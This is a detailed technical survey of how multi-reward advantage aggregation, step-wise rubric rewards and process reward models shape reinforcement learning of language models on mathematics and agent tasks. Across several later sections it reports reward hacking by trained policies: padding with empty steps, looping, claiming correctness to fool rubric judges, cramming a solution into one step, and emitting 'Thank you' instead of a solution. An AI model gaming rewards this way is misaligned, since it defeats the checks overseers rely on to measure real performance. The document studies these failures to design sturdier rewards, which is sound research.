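If one criterion matters more than the others, a weighted sum of advantages may not preserve that priority. A rollout can have a negative advantage on the main objective but a positive sum, because its advantage on an auxiliary objective is large and positive. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026) call this priority inversion in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*.

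Their method is called Primary Advantage Policy Optimization (PAPO). It first normalises the two rewards separately, as GDPO does. If the main advantage A_m and the auxiliary advantage A_a have the same sign, or if either is zero, PAPO adds them. If their signs differ, the auxiliary advantage can only shrink the main one:

$$A = \begin{cases} A_m + \alpha A_a & \text{if } A_m A_a \ge 0 \\[4pt] A_m\left[1 - \tanh\!\left(\dfrac{\alpha |A_a|}{|A_m|}\right)\right] & \text{if } A_m A_a < 0 \end{cases}$$

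Here α sets the strength of the auxiliary reward, and the formula omits a small constant that prevents division by zero. As its input grows, tanh rises from 0 towards 1 but never reaches 1, so the result always keeps the sign of A_m. PAPO then normalises the results within the group again.

Suppose two of four rollouts find x = 5 and two find x = 11, and only one of the wrong ones is short. With α = 1 and equal weights, the advantages are:

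| Rollout | Added first | Normalised first | PAPO, before last step | PAPO, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, long | +0.58 | +0.42 | +0.48 | +0.77 |
| Right, long | +0.58 | +0.42 | +0.48 | +0.77 |
| Wrong, short | +0.58 | +0.73 | −0.06 | +0.13 |
| Wrong, long | −1.73 | −1.58 | −1.58 | −1.67 |

Separate normalisation ranks the short wrong answer above both right ones because being short is rare in this group, while PAPO ranks it below them. Yuan and colleagues prove that PAPO always ranks a rollout with a positive main advantage above one with a negative main advantage. The proof covers only the order, though. The last step subtracts the group's mean, which is negative here, so the short wrong answer still gets a positive advantage and training slightly encourages it.

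The proof also does not cover groups in which the main advantage is zero, such as those where every rollout fails. In these groups, PAPO's formula gives αA_a for each rollout, and the last normalisation cancels α, as in Wang's experiment. A gate would avoid this, but it would also remove the distinctions among failed attempts that PAPO is designed to keep.

Yuan and colleagues tested PAPO with Qwen3-8B, using correctness as the main reward and staying within 8,000 tokens as the auxiliary one. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 53.4% before training, 51.0% with GRPO, 50.9% with GDPO and 59.9% with PAPO. PAPO also kept the most responses within the limit (87.6%, compared with 81.2% for GRPO and 77.6% for GDPO). About two thirds of its nine-point accuracy lead over GDPO comes from 11 problems in the two AIME sets, which have only 30 problems each. On the 500 problems from MATH,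 its lead was 4.6 points. In a tool-use test where the auxiliary reward favoured fewer calls, accuracy was 87.7% with GRPO, 86.9% with GDPO and 89.9% with PAPO.

A version for PPO applies the same rule to every token, with separate predictions of the main and auxiliary rewards. This is closer to step supervision because the two objectives can agree in one part of a solution and conflict in another. It raised average accuracy in mathematics to 56.6%, from 43.6% with ordinary PPO. But both rewards in this test applied to the whole response, so the result doesn't show how the rule would work with a separate score for each step.

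### Later tests of GDPO

Other groups have had mixed results with GDPO. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) support it for rewards on very different scales. They trained models without known answers, using one reward for agreement among a group's answers and another for the model's confidence in its own text. When they added the rewards before normalising them, the confidence reward had about ten times as much influence on the updates as the agreement reward, and accuracy was lower than with separate normalisation. Training with GDPO alone still broke down after about 240 steps, and they needed a further penalty to prevent this. Ye and colleagues also report better image captions with GDPO than with GRPO. Their rewards came from judges that scored correctness, completeness and language, so this is one of the closer tests to training on a rubric.

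In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training on a small budget, Verma (2026) describes four unsuccessful GDPO runs with a search agent and recommends making auxiliary rewards conditional on correctness. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) found almost no difference between GDPO and GRPO when they trained models to write code with seven rewards, including ones for valid syntax, passing every test and speed. The two methods' average accuracy on four benchmarks differed by at most 0.2 points for three model sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points for the largest.

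The most critical results come from *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026), which trained two models for correct answers and limited length. It also tested separate normalisation without GDPO's batch step. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and the share of responses within the limit.

| Method | Accuracy, 4B | Within limit, 4B | Accuracy, 8B | Within limit, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
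| Before training | 25.8% | 90.4% | 33.3% | 94.3% |
| Added first | 39.0% | 96.4% | 46.3% | 98.7% |
| Normalised separately, no batch step | 38.8% | 96.2% | 45.4% | 98.8% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% | 14.7% | 100.0% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 99.9% | 47.5% | 99.9% |

GDPO made both models much less accurate than before training. Amplification of the length criterion can't explain this alone. Length was close to constant, since more than 90% of responses were already within the limit at the start, and separate normalisation amplifies such a criterion even without the batch step. Yet separate normalisation without that step did almost as well as adding the rewards first. The failure must therefore involve the batch step or the way Jiang and colleagues implemented it. In their tool-use results, however, the batch step helped. With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 44.3% without the batch step,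 60.1% with GDPO and 58.4% when they added the rewards first. Such large reversals suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the task and the training settings.

DVAO, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, also normalises each reward separately, but it multiplies each weight by the reward's standard deviation in the group. They present this as a way to reduce the influence of noisy criteria that hardly vary. In the formula, the multiplication simply undoes the division:

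$$A = \frac{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k A_k}{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k} = \frac{\sum_k w_k (r_k - \bar r_k)}{\sum_k w_k \sigma_k}$$

DVAO's numerator is the total reward minus its mean, as in GRPO, but the denominator differs. Unlike GRPO's denominator, DVAO's doesn't shrink when the rewards conflict, so DVAO's advantages are never larger than GRPO's.

CorrGRPO, the method Hu and colleagues propose, also keeps GRPO's numerator. Its denominator depends on how strongly the rewards are correlated but not on their scales. In their coding tests, it had the highest average accuracy at all four model sizes, beating GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points.

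Both methods therefore give the same advantage to any two rollouts in a group that have the same total reward. GDPO was meant to reduce this loss of distinctions, yet both methods did better than GDPO in their developers' own tests. For rewards on whole responses, the size of the updates may matter more than distinguishing between combinations of rewards with the same total. A rubric for reasoning steps could be different, because a step with an arithmetic slip and a step that uses an invalid rule may well get the same total but need different corrections.

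## Giving each step its own rubric reward

A rubric can treat an arithmetic slip and an invalid rule differently in training if each criterion affects only the step it concerns. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics with a method called Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards (SRaR). A judge matches each criterion to one step of a solution, and that step gets a reward or penalty on top of the advantage from the final answer. Chen and colleagues present SRaR as an extension of AutoRubric's approach, which also derives criteria from individual steps but rewards the solution as a whole.

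### Right steps in wrong answers

Xie, Zhao and colleagues first measured how often one reward for a whole rollout credits or blames the wrong steps. Qwen3-8B, with its extended "thinking" mode switched off, wrote 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems, and a judge marked each step right or wrong. The published counts add up to 997 solutions:

| Solutions | Number | Right steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
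| Right answer, every step right | 194 | 1,012 | 0 |
| Right answer, at least one step wrong | 194 | 566 | 350 |
| Wrong answer, every step right | 18 | 101 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, at least one step wrong | 591 | 1,521 | 1,630 |

An outcome reward would therefore credit the wrong steps in correct answers (18.2% of the steps in those answers) and penalise the correct steps in wrong answers (49.9%). Half of the correct answers contained a wrong step. Uesato's annotators found one in only 12.4% of correct answers to grade-school problems, but the problems here were harder and a model judged the steps.

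The share of useful steps is probably lower than the 49.9%. The judge was told to assume that all earlier steps were correct, so a step that follows correctly from a mistake counts as right. For example, a solution might factor x² − 9 as (x − 3)(x − 3) and then solve x − 3 = 8 correctly. The judge would accept that last step, although a correct solution would not include it.

In *CoCA*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict between criteria when they trained models with rubrics. They measured the share of rollouts whose overall advantage had the opposite sign to at least one criterion's contribution. It reached 54.6% on medical questions and 50.4% on scientific ones.

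### How SRaR gets its rubrics

For each problem, GPT-5 writes several solutions, and a comparison with the known answer sorts them into right and wrong. GPT-5 then reads both groups and writes a rubric of at most about eight items that capture the difference. Three types of item affect the step rewards:

- A SUGGEST item describes a key step of the solution and earns a reward if the policy performs it.
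- A PITFALL item describes a mistake and brings a penalty if the policy makes it.
- A BONUS item describes an optional approach that is especially efficient or elegant, and earns a reward if the policy uses it.

A fourth type, ANSWER, gives the correct final answer, which the outcome reward already covers. The dataset has 16,560 problems, with an average of 4.59 SUGGEST, 1.26 PITFALL and 0.67 BONUS items per problem.

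In one problem, x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and the task is to find xy + 1/(xy). Multiplying the equations and expanding the left side gives xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12, so the answer is 10. The rubric has one SUGGEST item each for multiplying, expanding, and isolating the result. Its PITFALL item is a wrong expansion, especially one that leaves out the 2, and its BONUS item is finding the answer without solving for x and y separately.

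Gemini 3 Flash checked 51,583 items and judged 98.0% of them correct, relevant and properly labelled. Two of the researchers agreed with it on 92% of a sample of 100. But valid items can still miss the policy's mistakes. In 100 rollouts from training, wrong solutions triggered only 24.2% of their PITFALL items. With 1.26 such items per problem, that is about 0.3 triggered items per wrong solution, so roughly 70% or more of the wrong solutions made mistakes that no PITFALL item described. One likely reason is that these items come from the mistakes of GPT-5, a much stronger model than the policy.

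Right solutions in the same sample met 74.2% of their SUGGEST items, compared with 24.7% for wrong ones. The items clearly help distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, but right solutions still missed about a quarter of them, perhaps because they took a different approach.

### From verdicts to advantages

During training, the prompt tells the policy to start each step with a numbered heading. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, reads the solution and the rubric. For each item j it reports whether the solution meets the description and which step k_j the item concerns. SRaR turns each verdict into a score:

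$$\delta_j = \begin{cases} +0.8/N_S & \text{if } j \text{ is a SUGGEST item that the solution meets}\\ -1/N_P & \text{if } j \text{ is a PITFALL item and the solution makes the mistake}\\ +1/N_B & \text{if } j \text{ is a BONUS item that the solution meets}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

N_S, N_P and N_B are the numbers of items of each type in the rubric. The values 0.8, −1 and 1 are budgets, which keep a long list of items from earning more than a short one. The score of step k in rollout i is the sum over the items that the judge assigned to it, and SRaR normalises this score across rollouts:

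$$d_{k,i} = \sum_{j:\,k_j=k} \delta_j, \qquad \bar d_{k,i} = \frac{d_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

The mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k cover only the rollouts in which the judge assigned at least one item to step k. If there is just one such rollout, its normalised score is 0. Every token t in step k then receives

$$\hat A_i^{(t)} = \frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)} + \bar d_{k,i}$$

where r_i is 0.9 for a right answer plus 0.1 for the required format. (The formulas omit the usual small constant in the denominators.) Like GDPO, SRaR normalises the two rewards separately, but it also normalises each step number by itself.

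Suppose we sample four rollouts for the problem above. Each multiplies in step 1, expands in step 2 and states the result in step 3. Rollout 4 omits the 2 and gives the answer 12. Each SUGGEST item is worth 0.8/3, or 0.267, so step 2 scores 0.267 in the first three rollouts and −1 in the fourth. The mean is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.548, which gives normalised scores of +0.577 and −1.732. The outcome advantages happen to have the same two values. The table leaves out the BONUS item, which applies to the whole solution, and assumes that the judge assigns the missing result in rollout 4 to step 3.

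| Step | Score, rollouts 1–3 | Score, rollout 4 | Normalised, rollouts 1–3 | Normalised, rollout 4 | Advantage, rollouts 1–3 | Advantage, rollout 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Multiply | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0 | 0 | +0.577 | −1.732 |
| 2. Expand | 0.267 | −1 | +0.577 | −1.732 | +1.155 | −3.464 |
| 3. State the result | 0.267 | 0 | +0.577 | −1.732 | +1.155 | −3.464 |

The penalty budget has no effect here. If the PITFALL item subtracted 0.1 instead of 1, step 2 of rollout 4 would score −0.1, but its normalised score would still be −1.732. Step 3 has no penalty and gets the same normalised score. When a step has only two different scores in a group, the normalised scores depend only on which score is higher and how many rollouts have each, so the budget cancels out, as the coefficient does in Wang's experiment.

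The budget affects the normalised scores again once there are three different scores. Suppose rollout 3 writes down the product in step 2 but doesn't expand it, and so scores 0. The normalised score of that step is +0.22 with the full penalty for rollout 4 and −0.67 with the milder penalty. A harsher penalty for a mistake in one rollout can therefore make training encourage a mediocre step in another.

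The table also shows that SRaR still penalises some correct steps in wrong answers. Rollout 4 multiplies the equations correctly, but so do all the others, so the step's normalised score is 0 and it receives the full outcome penalty of −1.732. This does little harm if all four first steps use nearly the same words, because the three positive advantages then offset the negative one.

More generally, let p be the share of rollouts in a group that perform a step correctly and q the share with right answers. If the step has only two possible scores, a right step in a wrong answer receives

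$$-\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}+\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

which is positive only if p + q is less than 1. By the same reasoning, a wrong step in a right answer gets a negative advantage only if p + q is more than 1. SRaR softens both of the errors that its diagnosis found, but for any given step in a group it can reverse only one of them. On easy problems it can discourage the wrong steps in right answers, and on hard ones it can encourage the right steps in wrong answers.

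### Accuracy and looping

Xie, Zhao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models and averaged their accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. They used the settings of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and changed only the reward. RaR, which gives the whole response one rubric reward, was the strongest alternative.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.40 | 54.63 |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 58.54 | 61.65 |
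| RGR-GRPO | 63.24 | 67.73 |
| DAPO, outcome reward | 67.26 | 72.31 |
| RaR | 68.96 | 73.06 |
| SRaR | 72.53 | 75.81 |

For both models, replacing the single rubric reward (RaR) with step rewards improved results more than adding the rubric reward to DAPO had. The smaller model improved most over RaR on AIME 2025 (5.8 points) and Olympiad Bench (5.6 points), but not at all on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions. The larger model gained 6.6 points on Minerva and 7.4 on Olympiad Bench, but less than a point on each of the other four benchmarks. Minerva and Olympiad Bench account for 85% of its total gain, and both were scored on a single answer per problem, whereas the AIME and AMC results are averages over 32 answers.

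The larger model's results cast doubt on one of the paper's explanations. For the smaller model, the gain over RaR was larger on benchmarks whose solutions have more steps, with a correlation of 0.91 across the six. But for the larger model, Minerva has the shortest solutions, at 1.6 steps, and one of the largest gains, while AIME 2025 has the longest solutions, at 3.6 steps, and a gain of only 0.8 points.

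A better-supported explanation is that SRaR produces fewer endless solutions. On AIME 2025, many of the RaR model's responses kept revising the same calculation, often until they reached the length limit. On one geometry problem, the RaR model wrote 30,922 characters, including 34 self-correction phrases, without giving an answer, while the SRaR model solved the problem in 6,640 characters. Xie, Zhao and colleagues counted a response as looping if it had more than 20 self-correction phrases, repeated a step heading or had more than 10% duplicate paragraphs.

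| Measure | Untrained | RaR | SRaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping responses | 56.8% | 48.1% | 26.5% |
| Accuracy when looping | 25.9% | 24.2% | 42.5% |
| Accuracy otherwise | 16.1% | 53.4% | 52.8% |
| Self-correction phrases per response | 0.9 | 25.4 | 14.8 |

When they didn't loop, the RaR and SRaR models were about equally accurate. SRaR's lead on this benchmark comes from looping less often and from reaching the right answer more often when it does loop. Results on Olympiad Bench fit this pattern. On the 20% of problems where the untrained model wrote the longest responses, SRaR led RaR by 13.4 points and used 3,645 tokens per response, compared with 5,933 for RaR. On the 20% with the shortest responses, SRaR led by only 0.7 points.

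The paper attributes the looping to RaR's reward, which the policy could raise through visible effort such as rechecking its work. The sharp rise in self-correction phrases supports this explanation, but the looping rate does not, because the untrained model looped more often than the RaR model. Comparing RaR with SRaR also can't show how much of the self-correction comes from the rubric rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

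The evidence that SRaR improves reasoning is much weaker than the evidence that it improves accuracy. Xie, Zhao and colleagues had a judge check every step of one solution to each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. They report that 46.7% of the SRaR model's solutions had a right answer and no wrong step, compared with 34.5% for RaR, or 14 solutions against 10. Two of RaR's 12 solutions with right answers contained a wrong step, and none of SRaR's 14 did. If the two flawed solutions were distributed at random among these 26, both would be RaR's about 20% of the time. The untrained model's right answers also had no wrong steps, but there were only four of them.

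### What the ablations show

Several further training runs with the 8-billion-parameter model change one part of SRaR at a time:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full SRaR | 72.53 |
| Outcome and rubric merged into one reward | 72.06 |
| One type of rubric item | 70.89 to 71.97 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge | 70.86 |
| No step normalisation | 56.76 |

Assigning rewards to steps matters more than using several types of items. With only SUGGEST items, SRaR scored 71.39 and RaR 68.53, a gap of 2.9 points. The gap was 3.6 points with all three types.

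Keeping the outcome and rubric rewards separate has little effect. A merged version of SRaR combines them into one reward before normalising it, then gives the result to the steps that the judge scored. This version was slightly better than full SRaR on three benchmarks, worse on AIME 2025 and Olympiad Bench, and equal on Minerva. It beat RaR by 3.1 points, compared with 3.6 for full SRaR.

Removing step normalisation had by far the largest effect. The policy learned to put its entire solution under the heading for step 1, which in one example ran to more than 4,000 tokens. It did this because every token in a step receives the step's whole score. If a solution meets three SUGGEST items in three separate steps, each token gets 0.267, but if it meets all three in one step, each token gets 0.8. Normalisation removes this extra reward when every rollout earns it.

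But this comparison doesn't show that SRaR needs to divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting each step's mean would alone cancel a score that all rollouts share. Dividing by each step's own standard deviation also gives a trivial difference at one step as much weight as a serious one at another. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) tested an alternative that subtracts each step's mean but divides by one standard deviation for all steps. This alternative learned faster than normalising each step separately and ended with similar rewards. Flow-matching models generate data by gradually transforming noise, so the result may not carry over to written reasoning.

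The amount of rubric data also matters. After one pass through 1,000 problems, accuracy was 22.3% on AIME 2025 and 70.7% on AMC 2023, slightly below the untrained model. After one pass through 16,000, the figures were 37.2% and 87.3%. Some of this improvement must come from longer training, since a pass through the larger set has 16 times as many updates.

### Assigning a criterion to the right step

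For each rubric item, SRaR needs the judge to get both the verdict and the step number right. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of verdicts and 80.7% of step numbers. The second figure excludes items for which either the judge or the annotators found no suitable step. If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, the judge and annotators agreed on both the verdict and the step for about 72% of the remaining items.

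If a rubric item is assigned to the wrong step, the step that earned the credit loses it and another step receives it. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of misplaced credit using their method, CoCA, which measures how much the policy's prediction of each token changes when a criterion is added to the prompt, and gives more of that criterion's credit to the tokens with the largest changes. CoCA averaged 64.5% on seven medical and scientific benchmarks, compared with 60.3% when every token received the same credit. When they moved the same weights to random tokens, the average fell to 53.1%, below the untrained model's 55.3%. This shows that detailed credit in the wrong place can be worse than uniform credit, although a judge that is usually right would misplace much less credit than random placement does.

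Replacing SRaR's judge with Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered the score by 1.7 points, almost half of SRaR's lead over RaR. The paper suggests that normalisation averages out some of the judge's errors. Normalisation cancels a mistake that the judge makes in every rollout, but it enlarges one that the judge makes in only one rollout, as it does with other criteria that rarely vary.

### Step 2 is not always the same step

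SRaR compares step 2 of one rollout with step 2 of the others, even if those steps do different things. Suppose that in the worked example rollout 3 multiplies and expands in its first step and states the result in its second. Its first step now scores 0.533 and the other three first steps score 0.267, so the normalised scores are +1.732 and −0.577. With the outcome advantage added, the first step of rollout 3 gets +2.31 and the equally correct first steps of rollouts 1 and 2 get 0, although all three solutions contain the same mathematics.

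Normalisation reduces the incentive to put everything into one step, but does not remove it. The full method didn't collapse in the experiments. Still, solutions averaged only 1.6 to 3.6 steps, so one step often covers several moves, and merging two steps changes most of the comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues argue that linking criteria to steps doesn't by itself preserve what each criterion contributes to the advantage. The example shows how this can fail, since rollouts 1 and 2 lose credit to rollout 3 without missing any criterion. CoCA avoids this by comparing rollouts on each criterion before it decides where the credit goes:

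$$A_{ij} = \frac{s_j\,(z_{ij}-\bar z_j)}{\sum_{l:\,s_l>0} s_l}$$

Here z_ij is 1 if rollout i meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, z̄_j is the group's average, and s_j is the criterion's weight. All four rollouts multiply the equations, so that criterion contributes nothing to any of them, whichever step they do it in. CoCA also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a milder penalty stays milder.

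The problem may be worse for agents, whose steps depend on what they have already found. *EG-GRPO* (2026) notes that search steps taken with different knowledge are not directly comparable. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's steps with almost the same formula as SRaR but compares steps taken in similar situations instead of steps with the same number.

### Steps that a solution leaves out

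A rubric can require a step that a solution doesn't contain. Suppose rollout 4 states that xy + 1/(xy) = 12 without ever expanding the product. It fails the SUGGEST item for expanding, but no text corresponds to that item. The judge's instructions allow it to answer −1 if there is no relevant step and 0 if an item concerns the whole solution. SRaR's formulas only cover steps numbered from 1, so a verdict with either answer applies to no tokens. The BONUS item in this rubric has the same problem, because not solving for x and y is a property of the whole solution.

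An omission can therefore escape the rubric penalty that an attempted but incorrect step would receive, depending on which step number the judge chooses. If the judge assigns the missing expansion to the step that states the result, that step is compared with the other rollouts' steps at the same step number. If the judge answers −1, the solution is left out of that comparison, and only the outcome reward can discourage the omission.

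SRaR can also miss a mistake that the rubric doesn't mention. If the judge assigns no rubric item to a step, the step gets only the outcome advantage, even if its algebra is invalid. A PRM scores every step, but SRaR scores only the steps to which the judge assigns one of the seven or eight items.

### Whether the policy can game the rubric

A rollout can raise its overall advantage by gaming the rubric. Xie, Zhao and colleagues write that it can't, because the rubric reward never enters the outcome baseline. That premise is correct, but the baseline affects only the first term of the advantage, and the rubric score is added afterwards. Suppose half of eight rollouts have the right answer, and one of the wrong ones is the only rollout to convince the judge that it met a SUGGEST item. Its outcome advantage is −1 and its normalised step score is +2.65, so training reinforces every token of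 that step with an advantage of +1.65.

In the SRaR paper's analysis, the training objective is the expected outcome reward plus the rubric reward, so a policy can improve by raising the judge's scores without solving more problems. The limit on each normalised score keeps this gain from being unlimited but doesn't prevent it. Giving the rubric reward only for correct answers would prevent it, but would also remove the credit for good steps in failed solutions, which is much of the reason for using SRaR.

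Other work shows that policies do find such weaknesses. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models write long self-evaluations to fool rubric judges. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a judge gave high scores to responses that merely claimed to be correct. A stricter prompt that gave no credit for such claims alone and required a supporting quotation for each content criterion lowered the mean score from 0.83 to 0.42. SRaR's judge returns only a verdict and a step number, without a quotation that a program could check.

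Another design is to let the rubric move credit between steps without adding any. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, do this for agents that use software tools. If a rollout's advantage A is positive, the weight w_j of step j is the share of its criteria that passed. If A is negative, the weight is the share that failed. With n_j tokens in step j and N in all steps together, each token of step j receives

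$$a_j = A\cdot\frac{N\,w_j}{n_j\sum_k w_k}$$

The total over all tokens remains A times N, and no step gets an advantage of the opposite sign to A. A long step also has no more influence than a short one, whereas SRaR gives every token the full score of its step. DRACO's overall reward also comes from a rubric, so the policy could still game that reward. If this rule instead distributed an outcome advantage, a step that fooled the judge in a wrong answer could at most avoid its penalty. However, a good step in a failed rollout can never earn a positive advantage.

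The rule could also penalize the correct first step of rollout 4. DRACO drops any criterion that no rollout fails, and a step left without criteria is assigned the average quality of the rollout's other steps. In the worked example, both other steps failed, so the first step would be penalized too.

On AppWorld, a test of multi-step tasks in simulated apps, distributing the credit this way raised the success rate from 82.1% to 85.3% when the judge wrote new criteria during training. With a fixed rubric, the success rate rose only from 81.1% to 81.9%, and the average across all tests fell slightly, from 52.7 to 52.0. Step credit seems to help mainly when the criteria match the policy's current mistakes, and matching those mistakes is also where SRaR's PITFALL items are weakest.

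## Adding up step rewards, and how models exploit them

SRaR scores each step separately and never adds the scores along a solution, but most methods that train on a PRM combine them. A step's return is the total reward from that step to the end of the rollout, and training reinforces a step more strongly when its return is higher. The rule for computing the return strongly affects what kind of solution the policy learns to write.

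Suppose a PRM scores each step of a solution to (x² − 9)/(x − 3) = 8 by the estimated chance of reaching the right answer. The estimate is 0.6 at the start, 0.7 after factoring, 0.9 after cancelling and 1.0 after the step that gives x = 5. The table compares this solution with four variants. The padded variants restate x + 3 = 8 three times, and the wrong ones add 3 in the last step instead of subtracting it.

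| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum | Change from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.87 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| Right, padded | 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 | 5.3 | 0.88 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| Right, all in one step | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| Wrong | 0.7, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.57 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, padded | 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.73 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

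The sum rewards extra steps, enough here that the padded wrong solution beats the unpadded right one. If most scores were negative, the sum would reward short solutions instead. The average rises with any step that scores above it, so padding helps a little here, and it helps the wrong solution more. The minimum depends only on the worst step, so padding can't raise it, but combining all the steps into one can. The change in estimated success is the same for all three right solutions because the intermediate estimates cancel. It depends only on the final estimate, which adds little if a program can check the answer.

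### What happens when training uses the sum

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a reward for a right answer plus the sum of the PRM's scores for its steps. With the answer reward alone, accuracy on MATH rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. With the PRM scores added, accuracy was 11.2% after one pass through the data, and the model had learned to write many short, empty steps. One response began with steps such as "Establish formula", which scored above 0.9, and ended with single words and an emoji, which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. Even these low scores added to the return, which reached 146.42.

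Normalising the scores as in *DeepSeekMath* only delayed the decline: accuracy fell from 29.7% after two passes to 12.4% after five. Two other changes prevented it. One subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so good steps get a reward of zero and bad steps get a negative one. The other subtracts the next step's score from each step's score, so the later scores cancel and the return from a step contains only its own score. With both changes, accuracy was 31.4%, less than a point higher than with training on answers alone.

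Even a small reward for each step can make looping better for the policy than finishing. According to *Reasoning without Regret* (2025), finishing is better only if the reward for a repeated step is below (1 − γ) times roughly the value of reaching the goal. The discount factor γ is the number a later reward is multiplied by for each step of delay. If γ is 0.99 and the goal is worth 1, the limit is about 0.01. Without a discount, the limit is zero, and only the maximum response length stops the policy from collecting more reward. Padding can also occur when step rewards aren't added up. The looping under RaR arose with one rubric reward for the whole response.

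Partial credit for failed solutions raises the same problem. *Cliff* (2026) considers rewarding the correct steps before a solution's first mistake, and derives how small the reward must be so that a model can't gain by lengthening that part of a wrong solution. The limit is so low that the main experiments set the reward to zero. The paper adds that a longer correct part is an exploit only if the extra text is padding, which the judge has to recognise.

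### PURE and the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the sum itself for much of this reward hacking. When a PRM helps choose among finished solutions, it is common to rank each solution by its lowest step score. Their method, PURE, uses the same rule for training. If step w has the lowest score, the return from step t is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w\end{cases}$$

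The worst step and all the steps before it therefore share its score, since the earlier steps led to it. PURE implements this by changing the rewards and leaving the code that sums them as it is:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-r_j/T)}\; r_i$$

The fraction is a weight that is largest for the lowest score. As the temperature T approaches 0, the worst step's weight approaches 1 and the sum approaches the minimum. Cheng and colleagues use T = 0.1, which gives 0.10 for the wrong three-step solution above and 0.74 for the right one. Padding raises the right solution's score to 0.78, so a small incentive to pad remains. Setting T = 0.01 approximates the minimum more closely, but it gave lower accuracy in their tests (42.8%, against 45.6% with T = 0.1).

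One of their training examples has three planning steps followed by six solution steps, several of them wrong. When step rewards are summed, the planning steps have returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and every solution step has a negative return, including two that the PRM scored highly. Training would therefore encourage planning and discourage solving. Under PURE, all nine returns are negative, and the first wrong step has the lowest.

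Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three models on about 8,000 problems. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. For the results in the last column, a tenth of the training problems also had an outcome reward.

| Model | Untrained | Outcome reward | PURE | PURE and 10% outcome rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
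| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

When step rewards were summed, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was about 30%. PURE reached the same accuracy on MATH as the outcome reward in about 30% as many training steps. The best result in the table depends heavily on AMC, where nine more right answers on 40 problems account for 4.5 points of the five-point lead over the outcome reward. The other two models gained less, but their gains depend less on one benchmark.

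The scores come from the best saved checkpoints, and with PURE alone every run eventually ended in reward hacking. Cheng and colleagues describe three forms of it:

- **Planning without solving.** The policy listed identities and strategies for a trigonometry problem but never calculated anything. The sum encouraged this because planning steps had high scores.
- **One long step.** This came from a version that subtracted the other rollouts' average reward per step from every step. If that average is b, a solution with n steps loses nb in total, so fewer steps are better whenever b is positive. The policy stopped writing the blank lines that separate steps. Calculating the baseline per token, with a fixed maximum length as the divisor, removed the incentive.
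- **No solution at all.** The policy wrote only "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM reads from left to right and scores a harmless opening highly, without knowing that no solution will follow. In the run shown for PURE alone, this began at step 270. Outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems prevented it.

Outcome rewards did not prevent every failure. In a run with doubled process rewards, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at step 365, within five steps of first producing long, repetitive responses that still had right answers. The answer checker accepted these responses, and the PRM's training data had not included such repetition. Withholding the outcome reward from repetitive responses hardly helped, because the policy began to repeat itself in different words.

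Later experience with PURE is consistent with this. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) used PURE with two kinds of PRM, one trained on step labels and one trained without them, and had to stop some runs early because of reward hacking. For Qwen2.5-7B, both kinds led to hacking before training ended.

### Three exploits in ScalePRM

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that explains its verdicts, which might make it harder to fool than a PRM that only gives scores. They used no human labels or known answers, relying instead on majority votes over 16 independent checks of each step. The judge gives a reason and a verdict for every step, then a verdict y on the whole solution (1 for right, 0 for wrong). They tried several formulas for turning these verdicts into GRPO rewards, and the policy learned a different exploit depending on the formula.

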